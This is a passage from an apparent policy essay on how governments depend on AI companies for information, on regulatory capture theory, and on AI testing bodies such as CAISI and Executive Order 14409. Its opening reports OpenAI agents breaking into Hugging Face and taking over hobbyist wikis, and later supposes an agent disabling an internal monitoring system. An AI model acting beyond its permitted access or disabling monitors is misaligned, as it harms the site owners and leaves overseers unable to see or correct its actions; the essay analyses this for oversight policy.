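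OpenAI confirmed the incident only after the Reuters report, according to Fortune (2026). It then acknowledged a need for more transparency about unintended AI behaviour (Citizen Digital, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*), but did not immediately explain the delay. Reuters later found that the agents had used at least ten more sites. Helmut Leitner, who hosts six of the affected wikis, said OpenAI had not contacted him.

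| Incident | Began | OpenAI knew | Public learned | Who revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | 9 July | 18–20 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| Earlier search for weaknesses at Hugging Face | May | Unclear | Mid-September | Reuters |
| Activity on the German wiki | May | Weeks before 4 September | 4 September | Outside researchers and Reuters |

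These dates show what the public knew, and officials may have known more. OpenAI's July announcement mentions no report to a government body, but the company could have made one privately, and California and the EU require reports of some serious incidents. Still, anyone who relied on public information in August to judge how well OpenAI controlled its agents would not have known about the wiki.

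### Why Anthropic spoke up

Companies sometimes tell governments things they could have hidden. Anthropic warned officials about its own product, Mythos, and not only because of the leak. The leaked draft already contained the warning and the plan to give defenders a head start, so the company had intended to publish both.

Even so, Anthropic decided when to speak, whom to brief and which agencies could try the model. It made the public announcement six weeks after staff began using the model. The warning also benefited Anthropic by drawing attention to a powerful product and helping to reopen talks with a White House that had banned the company. OpenAI could expect no such benefit from announcing that its agents had taken over a hobbyists' website.

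The two OpenAI incidents are easier to compare because they involve the same company. OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack almost at once, but by then the victim had gone public and the FBI knew of the attack. It kept quiet about the wiki for weeks, when apparently nobody outside the company was asking about it. This fits the theory that companies disclose more when they expect someone else to expose them. The Hugging Face attack was also far more serious, which might explain the difference by itself. Under either explanation, companies are least likely to report the small early incidents that could warn a government of a larger one.

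Officials judging a company's silence can ask who else would know if something had gone wrong. The victim of a break-in may call the police, but if an agent disables a monitoring system inside the company, only the company's staff may ever find out.

### How much research AI already does

Governments also depend on companies to tell them how much AI is speeding up AI research. The size of that speedup may be the most important fact about the pace of progress, and most of the evidence about it is in companies' internal records.

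Kwon and Casper report that Amodei has said AI wrote about 90 percent of Anthropic's code, and that Altman set OpenAI the goal of having an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. A government cannot work out how much faster research has become from a share of code or a company's goal.

Even a precise success rate could leave governments unable to tell whether a company's AI has improved. Suppose Larch reports that its AI agents complete half of the research tasks that staff give them. The tasks come from Larch's own projects, so outsiders cannot repeat them or check what Larch counted as a success. They also cannot see how staff chose which tasks to hand over, which can affect the success rate. If the agents succeed at 80 percent of monitoring tasks and 30 percent of coding tasks, and 40 percent of the tasks are monitoring and the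 rest are coding, they will succeed at 50 percent overall. If staff learn what the agents are good at and raise the share of monitoring to 60 percent, the success rate will rise to 60 percent with the same model.

The success rate also does not measure how much the agents speed up Larch's research. If such tasks made up all of the research, and the agents did half of the work instantly, research would go twice as fast. If the tasks made up only a fifth of the work, the agents would save 10 percent of it, and research would go about 1.1 times as fast. A government planning for the next two years would want to know which case is closer to the truth.

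Anthropic's Mythos model improved by more than the earlier trend predicted, and the company had to decide whether AI's contribution to its research was the reason. It concluded that other factors explained the gains, and that Mythos had not crossed the company's threshold of compressing two years of progress into one. But it held this conclusion "with less confidence than for any prior model".

Kwon and Casper quote Amodei as saying that Claude plays a "very active role in designing the next Claude". An official should take this frank admission seriously, but cannot tell how large the role is without records of what Anthropic's researchers did, which ideas came from AI and how much each idea improved the model.

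### Would faster research leave governments further behind?

If AI made AI research much faster, but officials still took as long to arrange a briefing, test a model and write a report, companies would make more progress during each delay. The gap between what companies and governments know could then grow even if companies became no more secretive.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Barnett's main concern is that governments will lose the power to restrain AI, and his employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, warns of catastrophic risks from AI. If a government gets a report every three months, the computing power needed falls between reports by 24 percent at the slowest estimated rate and 64 percent at the fastest. If research went three times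 as fast, it would fall by 56 percent and 95 percent. A rule that applied only to models trained with more than a fixed amount of computing power could be out of date before the next report arrived.

Barnett warns that if governments lack visibility into AI development, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed. He also argues that there may be no clear sign that the time to act is running out, because nobody knows how to measure whether a model can speed up research enough to be dangerous. He therefore recommends that governments require companies to report their models' abilities, above all in automating AI research.

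*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published in 2025, describes a case of this kind. A fictional company, OpenBrain, keeps its best models for internal use and has each one help build the next. By September 2027, its AI makes about a year's progress every week. The public first hears of the most advanced model when a whistleblower leaks a memo, and allied governments discover that the United States has been showing them obsolete models. At that speed, a six-week delay like the one between Mythos's internal launch and its announcement would hide about six years of progress.

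The scenario is fiction and cannot show that any of this is likely. In it, OpenBrain briefs parts of the US government, and a few dozen officials know what an earlier model can do. Those officials find it hard to judge what the company tells them, and most of the government knows much less. The situation was similar in April 2026, when the NSA was using Mythos and CISA was not.

One objection is that more AI labour may not speed up progress much. AI can write code in minutes, but a training run may still take months, and experiments need chips that other projects also need. As in the Larch example, the work that AI doesn't speed up can limit the overall pace. If research speeds up by 10 percent, the extra progress hidden by a three-month delay is only what nine days of research would have produced at the old pace.

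Competition may also limit how long a company can keep an ability to itself. Clark expected rivals to match Mythos within months, and Chinese developers to publish models with similar abilities a year to a year and a half after that. Anyone can test an *open-weight model*, one whose parameters are public, so governments could eventually examine these abilities without a company's permission. But they would be testing abilities that the leading company had reached earlier, and if research accelerated, that company would be even further ahead by then.

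Governments could also use AI to speed up their own work. A testing body could use it to run thousands of tests and read the records overnight. This would shorten the delay between access and findings, but not the wait for access, which lasted for most of the Mythos case.

Very fast research could also make it hard for companies to keep track of their own work. OpenAI ran so many tests at once that staff had trouble monitoring them closely, according to Reuters' sources, and it learned from its victim what its agents had done. If AI takes over more of the research, managers may know less about what happens in their own laboratories. The visibility gap would then shrink without the government being any better informed. Requiring companies to report what managers know would not fix this, but detailed logs would at least let someone find out later what had happened.

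## When dependence becomes regulatory capture

Detailed logs help only if someone in government is willing and able to act on them. The fourth premise of the argument is that officials fail to correct what companies send. They may fail because they lack staff, time or access, or because of *regulatory capture*, which is industry influence, through identifiable channels, that makes policy serve private interests over the public interest.

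Suppose a health ministry drops a plan to require outside tests of hospital AI. Larch, a hypothetical company that sells a hospital AI model, had opposed the plan. The decision suits Larch, but it has at least five possible explanations.

| Explanation | What happened at the ministry |
|---|---|
| Dependence | It had no testers, so it relied on Larch's figures |
| Lobbying | It heard Larch's arguments and weighed them against other people's |
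| Honest agreement | It ran a trial and found, as Larch had said, that the tests caught nothing new |
| Error | An official misread a cost estimate that Larch had never seen |
| Capture | Its staff showed that the tests would save lives, but the minister sided with Larch, which had promised a data centre in the minister's constituency |

Lobbying can lead to regulatory capture, and a government's dependence on AI companies can make capture easier. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), a proposal for private regulators under government oversight, lists officials' reliance on information from industry as one of the subtler routes to capture. But a government can depend on a company without favouring it. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a risk to national security while Claude was the Pentagon's most important AI model.

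Officials who rely on a company for facts may still be serving the public as well as anyone could. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter describe political scientist Nolan McCarty's work on complicated industries, where honest regulators may make decisions that favour business because only business has the information. Even then, the public may be better off than if the government had banned the activity or left it unregulated.

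### Rewards, paperwork and prestige

The best-known account of capture concerns material rewards. Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, argued that industries obtain favourable regulation by offering political parties votes and resources, such as campaign contributions or jobs for party workers. In return, governments can do things that companies cannot, such as banning new competitors. Stigler thought established firms would often prefer such a ban to a subsidy, because new firms would arrive to share the subsidy. The industry usually prevails over the public, because each voter loses too little from any one favour to study it.

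Stigler tested this on American truck regulations of the early 1930s, when trucks were taking freight from the railways. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across 48 states, weight limits were higher where farmers had more trucks, where railways carried freight over longer distances and so faced less competition from trucks, and where more of the roads had good surfaces. These three factors explained about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheeled trucks. The first two fit Stigler's theory, but a state that wanted only to protect its roads would also have allowed heavier trucks on better ones.

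The same reasoning applies to official assessments. A finding that a new model is safe enough to sell may be worth billions of dollars to its developer, while hardly anyone else has enough at stake to pay for a second assessment.

Officials who want nothing from a company can still lose control of a decision when companies send them too much paperwork. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, describes how this happens when the US Environmental Protection Agency writes rules on pollution and toxic chemicals. The law requires the agency to consider everything people submit and sets almost no limit on how much they can send. Companies send studies, letters and comments, then file petitions and appeals once the rule is out. Public-interest groups run out of money to read it all and drop out. The agency's overstretched staff then hear mostly from the industry,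 which can get its way by exhausting them rather than convincing them. Wagner calls this *information capture*, and argues that it can happen even when officials are determined to resist and companies aren't trying to manipulate anyone.

If Larch sent the ministry 40,000 pages of test logs, three officials who each read 100 pages a day would need 133 working days, or more than six months. Larch would have hidden nothing, but it might have retrained the model by the time they finished. A law that simply demanded more information could create this problem, though critics of AI companies usually complain of too little. Wagner would make the senders do more to sort and condense what they submit. The ministry could also have an AI model read the logs, preferably one that Larch did not build.

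The third route to capture is through officials' own beliefs. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, asks why American regulators gave banks so much freedom before the crisis that began in 2007. Kwak suggests that officials more readily adopt the opinions of people who seem to belong to their own group, have higher status or move in the same social circles. In one experiment that Kwak cites, players offered more money to people the researchers had labelled "stars", supposedly for their answers to a trivia quiz but in fact almost at random. Kwak also describes a bank executive who, in 2010, introduced himself to a visitor he took for an official from a new consumer protection agency. "No, I'm one of you," replied the visitor, who worked for the bank's regulator.

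Kwak calls this *cultural capture* and accepts that it is usually impossible to prove. The regulators had respectable reasons for their actions, including the hope that freer banks would lend more cheaply. Kwak recalls in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture* (Kwak, 2013) that the hard part was distinguishing cultural capture from ordinary ideology.

The European Commission's forecast that AI would approach human reasoning in 2026 raises the same difficulty. The Commission may have trusted three chief executives because they were famous, or because they had seen research that few other people had. An investigator could try to separate these explanations by checking how the Commission treated the same forecast when it came from unknown researchers.

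### What would count as proof

Many accusations of capture rest on little more than a motive. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define capture as a process that consistently or repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". To prove it, an accuser must do three things:

- Set out what the public interest requires, in a form that evidence or argument could refute.
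- Show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted.
- Show that the industry meant this to happen and did enough to have plausibly caused it.

Some famous cases fail this test. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to try to abolish the industry's new regulator, because it could be made "of great use to the railroads". Later writers quoted the letter as evidence that the railways had captured the regulator. Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter shows only what one lawyer with a stake in the matter expected.

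Another supposed case of regulatory capture dates from 1927, when the Federal Radio Commission refused to open more frequencies to broadcasters. Historians commonly blamed the existing stations, which would have faced new competitors. According to Moss and Carpenter, there is no evidence that the stations applied improper pressure, and listeners and radio manufacturers supported the refusal too.

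Wagner's information capture can occur without intent, so it would not always meet this standard. Intent matters a great deal to anyone who wants to punish a company, but less to a minister who needs a reliable assessment, because 40,000 unread pages do the same damage whether or not Larch meant to overwhelm the ministry. Accidental flooding calls for better summaries and more readers, and a deliberate campaign may also call for penalties.

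The public interest is hard to define when people disagree about values. Carpenter suggested on ProMarket, a website about economics and politics, that researchers could use the aims Congress has written into law. Official assessments avoid much of this difficulty because they concern facts. If Larch persuades the ministry that its model cannot break into hospital networks, a later test can show the ministry was wrong, whatever anyone thinks the government should do about it.

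Capture also comes in degrees. Suppose a testing rule would prevent $100 million of harm a year at a cost of $30 million. If companies weaken it until it prevents only $60 million of harm, it still saves more than it costs. Carpenter and Moss call this *weak capture*, and the sensible response is to repair the rule. If the weakened rule prevents only $20 million of harm, it costs more than it saves. This is *strong capture*, which may justify abolishing the rule or starting again.

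Companies can also capture a government to get fewer rules, which Carpenter and Moss call *corrosive capture*. They think it is now probably more common than Stigler's kind, in which established firms seek rules that keep competitors out.

### Asking experts and counting news stories

Two studies have looked for capture in AI policy. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 17 experts on AI policy about how companies influence it in the United States.

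| Channel of influence | What it involves | Interviews that mentioned it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems officials take up | 15 |
| Advocacy | Arguing for particular policies, for example by lobbying | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shaping research, for example by funding it | 10 |
| Information management | Controlling what officials and others learn | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | Gaining officials' deference through prestige | 7 |
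| Media capture | Shaping news coverage | 7 |

The experts mainly feared that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that stressed some goals at the expense of others. The first two outcomes are forms of corrosive capture.

These numbers show how many experts mentioned a channel, but not how often companies use it or whether it works. Fifteen people may have mentioned agenda-setting because they had each seen it happen or because they had all read the same articles. Only nine mentioned information management, the channel closest to the concerns about system cards and unreleased models, but interviews are a poor way to find successful secrecy because experts cannot cite facts that a company has kept hidden from them. Asking officials which decisions they later regretted, and what they had not known at the time, might reveal more.

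In the other study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) drew up a list of 27 patterns of "corporate capture" from earlier research and media reports. They then looked for these patterns in 100 news articles published around four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act and the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 instances, or about two and a half per article.

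The two most common patterns were what the paper calls "narrative capture" and "elusion of law". Narrative capture especially involved claims that regulation stifles innovation and that rules are "red tape". Elusion of law covers breaches and disputed readings of competition, privacy, copyright and labour law. The paper also describes companies donating to political parties, officials owning shares in companies they regulate, and former policymakers taking jobs with AI companies.

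The sample covers weeks when politicians were negotiating or meeting in public, so companies had more reason than usual to speak up, and journalists had more reason to report it. It is therefore weak evidence of how often companies try to influence policy in an ordinary month, and it cannot include private briefings that no reporter heard about. Several articles can also describe the same event, so the 249 instances may represent fewer separate acts.

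Many of the instances would fall short of capture as Carpenter and Moss define it. A company that breaks copyright law harms someone but doesn't necessarily influence an official. A company that complains of red tape is lobbying, and the complaint may be correct. To establish capture, a researcher would still have to show that an official changed a policy because of the complaint and that the change harmed the public. In the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, one of the researchers acknowledges that they cannot draw a causal link between attempts at capture and citizens' loss of influence.

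The list is most useful for showing investigators where to look. Shareholdings and job offers leave records, so someone could compare the decisions of officials who had them with those of colleagues who did not. The evidence that AI companies try to shape policy is strong, but without such a comparison, the evidence that they have captured official assessments remains weak. The fourth premise can be true without capture, because even an independent official cannot correct a company's account of a model without access to it.

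### A company that wants its rivals regulated

A large AI company might ask for a law that requires every developer to pay for safety tests. If the tests cost $5 million a year, they would take up 0.01 percent of revenue at a company with $50 billion in revenue, but 25 percent at a start-up with $20 million. The law could protect both the public and the large company's market share.

A rule's burden on rivals is therefore not enough to show capture. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman. The US requirement that companies prove new drugs safe and effective is easier for large firms to meet than for small ones, and the banking reforms of 2010 led many small banks to close. Both sets of rules may still have done more good than harm.

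It would be more informative to offer the large company a version of the law that gave the same protection without the commercial advantage. The government could pay for the start-ups' tests, for example, or exempt models too weak to be dangerous. A company that mainly wanted safety should accept this version, so one that fought it without giving a safety reason would probably be seeking protection from competitors. Even then, the company would only have attempted capture, unless officials knew of the better version and still gave it the advantage.

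Stigler's evidence also suggests that politics does not always favour the biggest firms. When the US government limited oil imports in 1959, it gave the smallest refineries quotas equal to 11.4 percent of the oil they used, and the largest 3.8 percent. Small companies also have support from voters and legislators, so a law on AI could favour them.

### David Sacks and Dario Amodei

In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law for frontier AI companies that would require outside testing and let the government block risky training. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the plan was poorly received outside Anthropic. Axios reported that David Sacks, the presidential adviser, called it "regulatory capture".

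By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the charge was at best premature, because Congress had not adopted the plan and Anthropic had therefore not changed policy. Sacks could still be right that Anthropic was attempting capture, and the details of an earlier bill give that argument some support. In October he wrote that an "Anthropic-written" safety bill was circulating in Congress, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The bill would have applied to models whose training took more than 10^25 calculations. Sacks said that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley and damage start-ups.

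A rough estimate supports him on the threshold. If a rented chip costs $2 an hour and does 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second, 10^25 calculations take about 7 million chip-hours and cost $14 million. A leading model costs hundreds of millions, so a well-funded start-up could cross the threshold while remaining far behind the frontier.

But there is also a safety argument for a low threshold. By the slowest estimate Barnett cites, the computing power needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, so an ability that takes 10^26 calculations today would take 10^25 in about two years. The threshold alone is not enough to establish Anthropic's motive. The company's response to a proposal to raise the threshold, or to replace it with a test of what a model can do, would be better evidence.

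Sacks had made a different objection in September, when he asked why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). One answer is that a company that slows down alone may lose customers to competitors that don't, so it might sincerely want a law that binds everyone.

Unfortunately, members of a cartel want the same thing. Stigler wrote in 1971 that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not allowed a single new major airline since its creation in 1938. Carpenter and Moss consider the board probably the closest American case to fully proven capture, though even there they find the evidence of the industry's role incomplete. If Congress passed something like Amodei's plan, observers could tell a safety rule from a cartel by checking whether the regulator let new companies train large models when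 they passed the same tests as Anthropic.

The same standard applies to the other side. Sacks told CBS News that fears about AI were "becoming a panic", and the network summed up his position in the headline *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (CBS News, 2026). Leaving safety to developers suits companies that want no new rules, and Sacks invested in technology start-ups before he joined the administration. A critic could cite these facts as a motive, but they don't prove corrosive capture, just as Anthropic's market position doesn't prove the ordinary kind. In both cases an investigator would need to know whether officials had evidence against the policy, who met them before they chose it and what those people offered or threatened.

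### When the company is right

Officials may repeat a company's claims simply because they find them convincing. British ministers, for example, wrote a letter repeating Anthropic's warning about Mythos after the AI Security Institute had tested the model. The letter helped publicise Anthropic's product, but that was a side effect of a warning the evidence supported.

Cases where the evidence went against the company help distinguish persuasion from capture, because officials whom the facts had persuaded should change their minds when the facts change. If the institute had found Mythos no better than older models and ministers had still repeated Anthropic's warning, that would have been a reason to suspect capture.

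Without such an occasion, a long record of official errors may help. Honest mistakes should sometimes favour a company and sometimes hurt it. If each were equally likely, ten independent mistakes in a row would all favour the company by chance only about one time in 1,000. The investigator would have to decide beforehand what the company wanted officials to believe, since AI companies can gain from looking either more or less capable.

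Even ten mistakes in the company's favour would not prove capture. If all ten assessments used the company's figures, slanted figures could have caused every mistake even if officials did their best. The investigator would need to check what other evidence the officials had in their files. Dependence could explain the mistakes if officials had no better evidence and no way to get it. Capture becomes much more likely if they ignored a contrary test result, or turned down an offer of independent tests because the company objected.

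### Whether new rules invite capture

Some scholars think the best protection against capture is to give companies fewer rules to influence. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that new technologies, from the printing press to ChatGPT, have repeatedly led people from wonder to fear and then to hasty laws that protect established firms. Large technology companies have much to gain from shaping such laws, while each member of the public has little to lose. Regulators cannot gather all the knowledge they need, and their rules are slow to change after the technology has changed.

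Dickinson would rely mainly on existing general laws, such as those on fraud, contracts and compensation for harm, and let judges adapt them case by case. A fraud law that covers every business is harder for AI companies to shape in their favor than a law about AI, because banks, builders and their customers all have a stake in it.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also opposes a central AI regulator, but partly because doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies might try to turn the regulator against AI, which may threaten their incomes. The paper adds that in recent decades technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors. If so, Dickinson and Sacks may be overestimating how much the industry wants regulation.

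The main weakness of the case for fewer rules is that an industry may have lobbied to have none. Most of the fears that Wei and colleagues recorded concerned too little regulation, as did the most common slogans that Birhane and colleagues counted. Moss and Carpenter accept that deregulation is sometimes the right response to capture, but they think strong capture is rare and most captured rules are worth repairing.

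General law also tends to produce information late, because a court can usually order a company to hand over its records only after someone has suffered harm and sued. In April 2026 ministers needed to know within days what Mythos could do, which was too soon for any lawsuit to help. Abolishing an AI regulator would not remove the need for such information, because governments would still have to defend their networks and choose which models to buy. There would be one fewer official body that could be misled, but governments would depend on the companies for the facts as much as before.

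Dickinson's argument is strongest against detailed rules that quickly become outdated, such as a fixed limit on computing power, which also gives companies a specific number to lobby over. It is weaker against requiring companies to tell the government what tests have found. Companies would try to influence the wording of that requirement too, but the results could help officials notice when a company's advice on the next rule was wrong.

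## Government testing bodies and their independence

A government that tests a model itself does not have to take the company's word for what the model can do. How well a *government testing body*, such as the UK's AI Security Institute or CAISI in the United States, can correct a company's account depends on its independence, both from the companies whose models it tests and from the politicians it works for. That independence has five parts:

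- *Access*: it can get the right version of a model, early enough, without having to please the developer.
- *Money*: it can pay for staff and computing power without the companies' help.
- *Expertise*: its staff can design their own tests and find fault with a company's.
- *Freedom to publish*: it can release findings that embarrass a company or a minister.
- *Power to act*: someone has to respond to what it finds.

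A testing body can be honest without any power to act, but its correct warnings may change nothing if nobody has to respond to them. The table therefore includes power to act in its rough scores for late 2026.

| | United States (CAISI) | United Kingdom (AI Security Institute) | European Union (AI Office) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Fair: voluntary agreements | Fair: voluntary, but early | Strong in law |
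| Money | Weak: $10 million a year | Strong: £66 million a year | Fair: public money, some of it for hired testers |
| Expertise | Fair: able staff, but few | Strong: over 100 technical staff | Fair: a staff with many other duties |
| Freedom to publish | Weak for American models | Fair: publishes, but needs companies' goodwill | Unproven |
| Power to act | Weak | Weak in law, fair in practice | Strong in law |

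The European scores reflect legal powers and plans more than a record of testing.

### CAISI's weak position

CAISI began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, when leading companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with it, ABC News reports. Early agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI promised it access to major new models before and after their release. The agreements did not provide for publishing test results or cover every frontier company, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). CAISI later made agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, but in May 2026 the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, the web page describing them, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The agreements may still be in force.

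CAISI's regular budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. That would pay about 30 AI research scientists at $335,000 each, the average at a company such as Meta, and leave nothing for computing power. Transformer puts this year's funding at $15 million, which includes half of a $10 million government loan spread over two years. A bill before Congress would raise the budget to $20 million and establish CAISI in law. Another draft bill would authorise $100 million, but its sponsors had not introduced it by July.

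Despite CAISI's limited budget, many people consider its staff some of the best technical experts in Washington. They include Paul Christiano, who used to lead model alignment work at OpenAI. Even so, the system cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that the British institute found and none that CAISI found. Companies choose what goes into those cards, and CAISI may have reported problems privately, so this is only suggestive evidence that CAISI finds fewer weaknesses than the British institute.

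CAISI has also struggled to keep a leader. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into the job, partly because of the administration's dislike of Anthropic, according to Transformer. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. A department official described his appointment as interim from the start (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The head of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency, has filled in since, and CAISI still had no permanent director in November.

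As the removal of Burns suggests, any testing body will struggle to find independent staff, because most people with experience of frontier models got it at a frontier company. If it hires them, they may still be loyal to their former employers, but if it refuses, it will have few candidates. The usual remedy is to bar new staff from working on their former employer's models for a time. Excluding only people from a company that the government dislikes is worse than hiring from all frontier companies or from none, because the choice of testers then depends on politics.

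### What CAISI may publish

In June administration officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they carried out a new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The pause was narrower than some later accounts suggest. The CAISI publications NIST lists since June include guidance on preparing for incidents, a draft on measuring how much AI helps its users, and tests of three Chinese models, but no tests of American models.

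CAISI's tests of Chinese models may have become less complete. In a letter to the Commerce Secretary, Democratic congressman Khanna (2026) cited reports that CAISI had stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship, although it was supposed to study both under the administration's AI plan.

Objections to the pause came from both parties. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to the White House asking it to let CAISI publish as much as possible, arguing that open findings help other researchers and that businesses had learned about flaws in Chinese models from them. Budd also supported giving the NSA a role in testing alongside CAISI.

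A pause in publishing test results for American models is especially harmful because the United States uses those models. An official can read CAISI's report on how well a Chinese model can hack, but when choosing an American model for a hospital system, may have only the developer's system card unless CAISI shares its results privately.

### Moving the testers closer to the White House

In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage CAISI. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White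 House office. Critics quoted in the AP article fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry.

Later in November the administration picked Jay Clayton, who already ran US intelligence and coordinated AI policy, to also lead the White House cyber office until the Senate confirms a new director (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*). If the October plan went ahead, some of CAISI's leaders may now report to the intelligence chief.

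There is a good argument for the move. A White House official said that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring CAISI's leaders closer to where officials make decisions about AI, and the events of June support this. CAISI appears to have tested Anthropic's latest models days before the Commerce Department blocked foreigners from using them, and Fall received a briefing on the models' capabilities, but Transformer found that the tests had little influence on the decision. The decision came out of a contest between David Sacks, the president's adviser, the White House chief of staff, the Treasury Secretary, several business leaders and, to a lesser extent, Lutnick.

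That episode bears on the fourth premise of the argument, that officials fail to correct what companies tell them. In June the government had its own testers and, apparently, results, but senior officials may still have decided without consulting them. A better system card or a larger testing budget would not have prevented that. Bringing the testers closer to the White House might, but it also gives the people who want a particular decision more control over the evidence for it. With publication paused, nobody outside could tell whether they had used that control.

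### How Executive Order 14409 works

The order behind the pause is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. An executive order instructs federal agencies but cannot by itself create new duties for companies. The text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a process that works roughly as follows:

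1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA, which protects civilian networks, build a classified benchmark of how well AI models can hack, and set a threshold.
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development crosses the threshold.
3. The NSA's director decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and others. A model that crosses the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model".
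4. The developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licences or advance approval for new models. It covers only hacking, so a model that made it much easier to produce a biological weapon, or that greatly sped up AI research, would not become a covered model unless it was also good at breaking into computers. The order does not mention CAISI, although it directs the agencies to consult NIST.

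An earlier version would have given the government 90 days. Trump rejected it hours before a planned signing ceremony, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. Sacks, who reportedly led opposition to the earlier text, said 30 days would let the companies take part without delaying new models.

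The process is not entirely voluntary. Christopher Koopman, who runs a think tank called the Abundance Institute, pointed out that the NSA can label a model whether or not its developer takes part. The NSA would find it hard to assess an unreleased model without the developer's help, but it could test any model on sale. Companies also have reason to fear the consequences of refusing. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department cut off foreign access to Anthropic's two newest models, and developers would probably consider that when deciding whether to volunteer their next model.

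The Congressional Research Service, which advises American lawmakers, says the process could miss a dangerous model if a major developer declines to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short. It adds that the order relies on existing budgets, so it is unclear who will pay for the benchmark.

The NSA also has a stake in the outcome because it uses the models it judges. It fought to keep Mythos when the rest of the Pentagon was abandoning Anthropic. Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum telling national security agencies to work with industry to get the most advanced models. Calling a model "covered" can give the government up to 30 days of early access, so an agency that wants the newest models has a reason to set the threshold low. It also has a reason to set it high if it wants to stay on good terms with a supplier. Because the benchmark is classified,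 either bias would be hard to detect.

### The framework nobody can read

The White House said it had finished the voluntary framework on 1 August, but did not publish it. On 7 August the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, requested it under the Freedom of Information Act. On 1 September the group sued the National Cyber Director's office, the White House science office, the Commerce Department and the Treasury. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out the group's complaint that officials were choosing which companies could release products, and which customers could use them, with no outside oversight. The framework was still secret when CBS News (2026) reported on it on 10 September.

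The science office then released 132 pages, almost entirely blacked out. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) found little in them beyond the names of two participating officials, Kratsios and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer. On 15 September, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the framework, the terms for companies joining a related cybersecurity clearinghouse, the documents identifying trusted partners, and the legal basis for the arrangement.

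On 30 October the National Cyber Director's office told Protect Democracy that it was withholding all 30 records it had found on the White House's framework for reviewing AI before release. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government refused despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the index that came with the refusal.

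| Records | Pages | Dates (2026) | Main grounds for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The framework | 7 | 31 July | National security, internal deliberation |
| A draft executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May | Internal deliberation, legal advice |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which partners could have early access | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | National security, commercial secrets |

The index shows that the government was already clearing partners on 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework, so it was making decisions before it had finished the rules. According to the index, the names of the trusted partners came from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted to the government. The government may have added or removed names, but its choice of who could prepare for a dangerous model seems to have started from a list of the developer's existing customers.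 A hospital or water company that was not a customer might never have been considered.

### What should stay secret

Some of the secrecy makes sense. If companies could read a benchmark's questions, they could train models on the answers, as happened by accident with SWE-bench Verified, a public coding test. Publishing a detailed account of how a model broke into a network would help criminals do the same. Companies would also be less willing to hand over customer lists that their competitors could later request.

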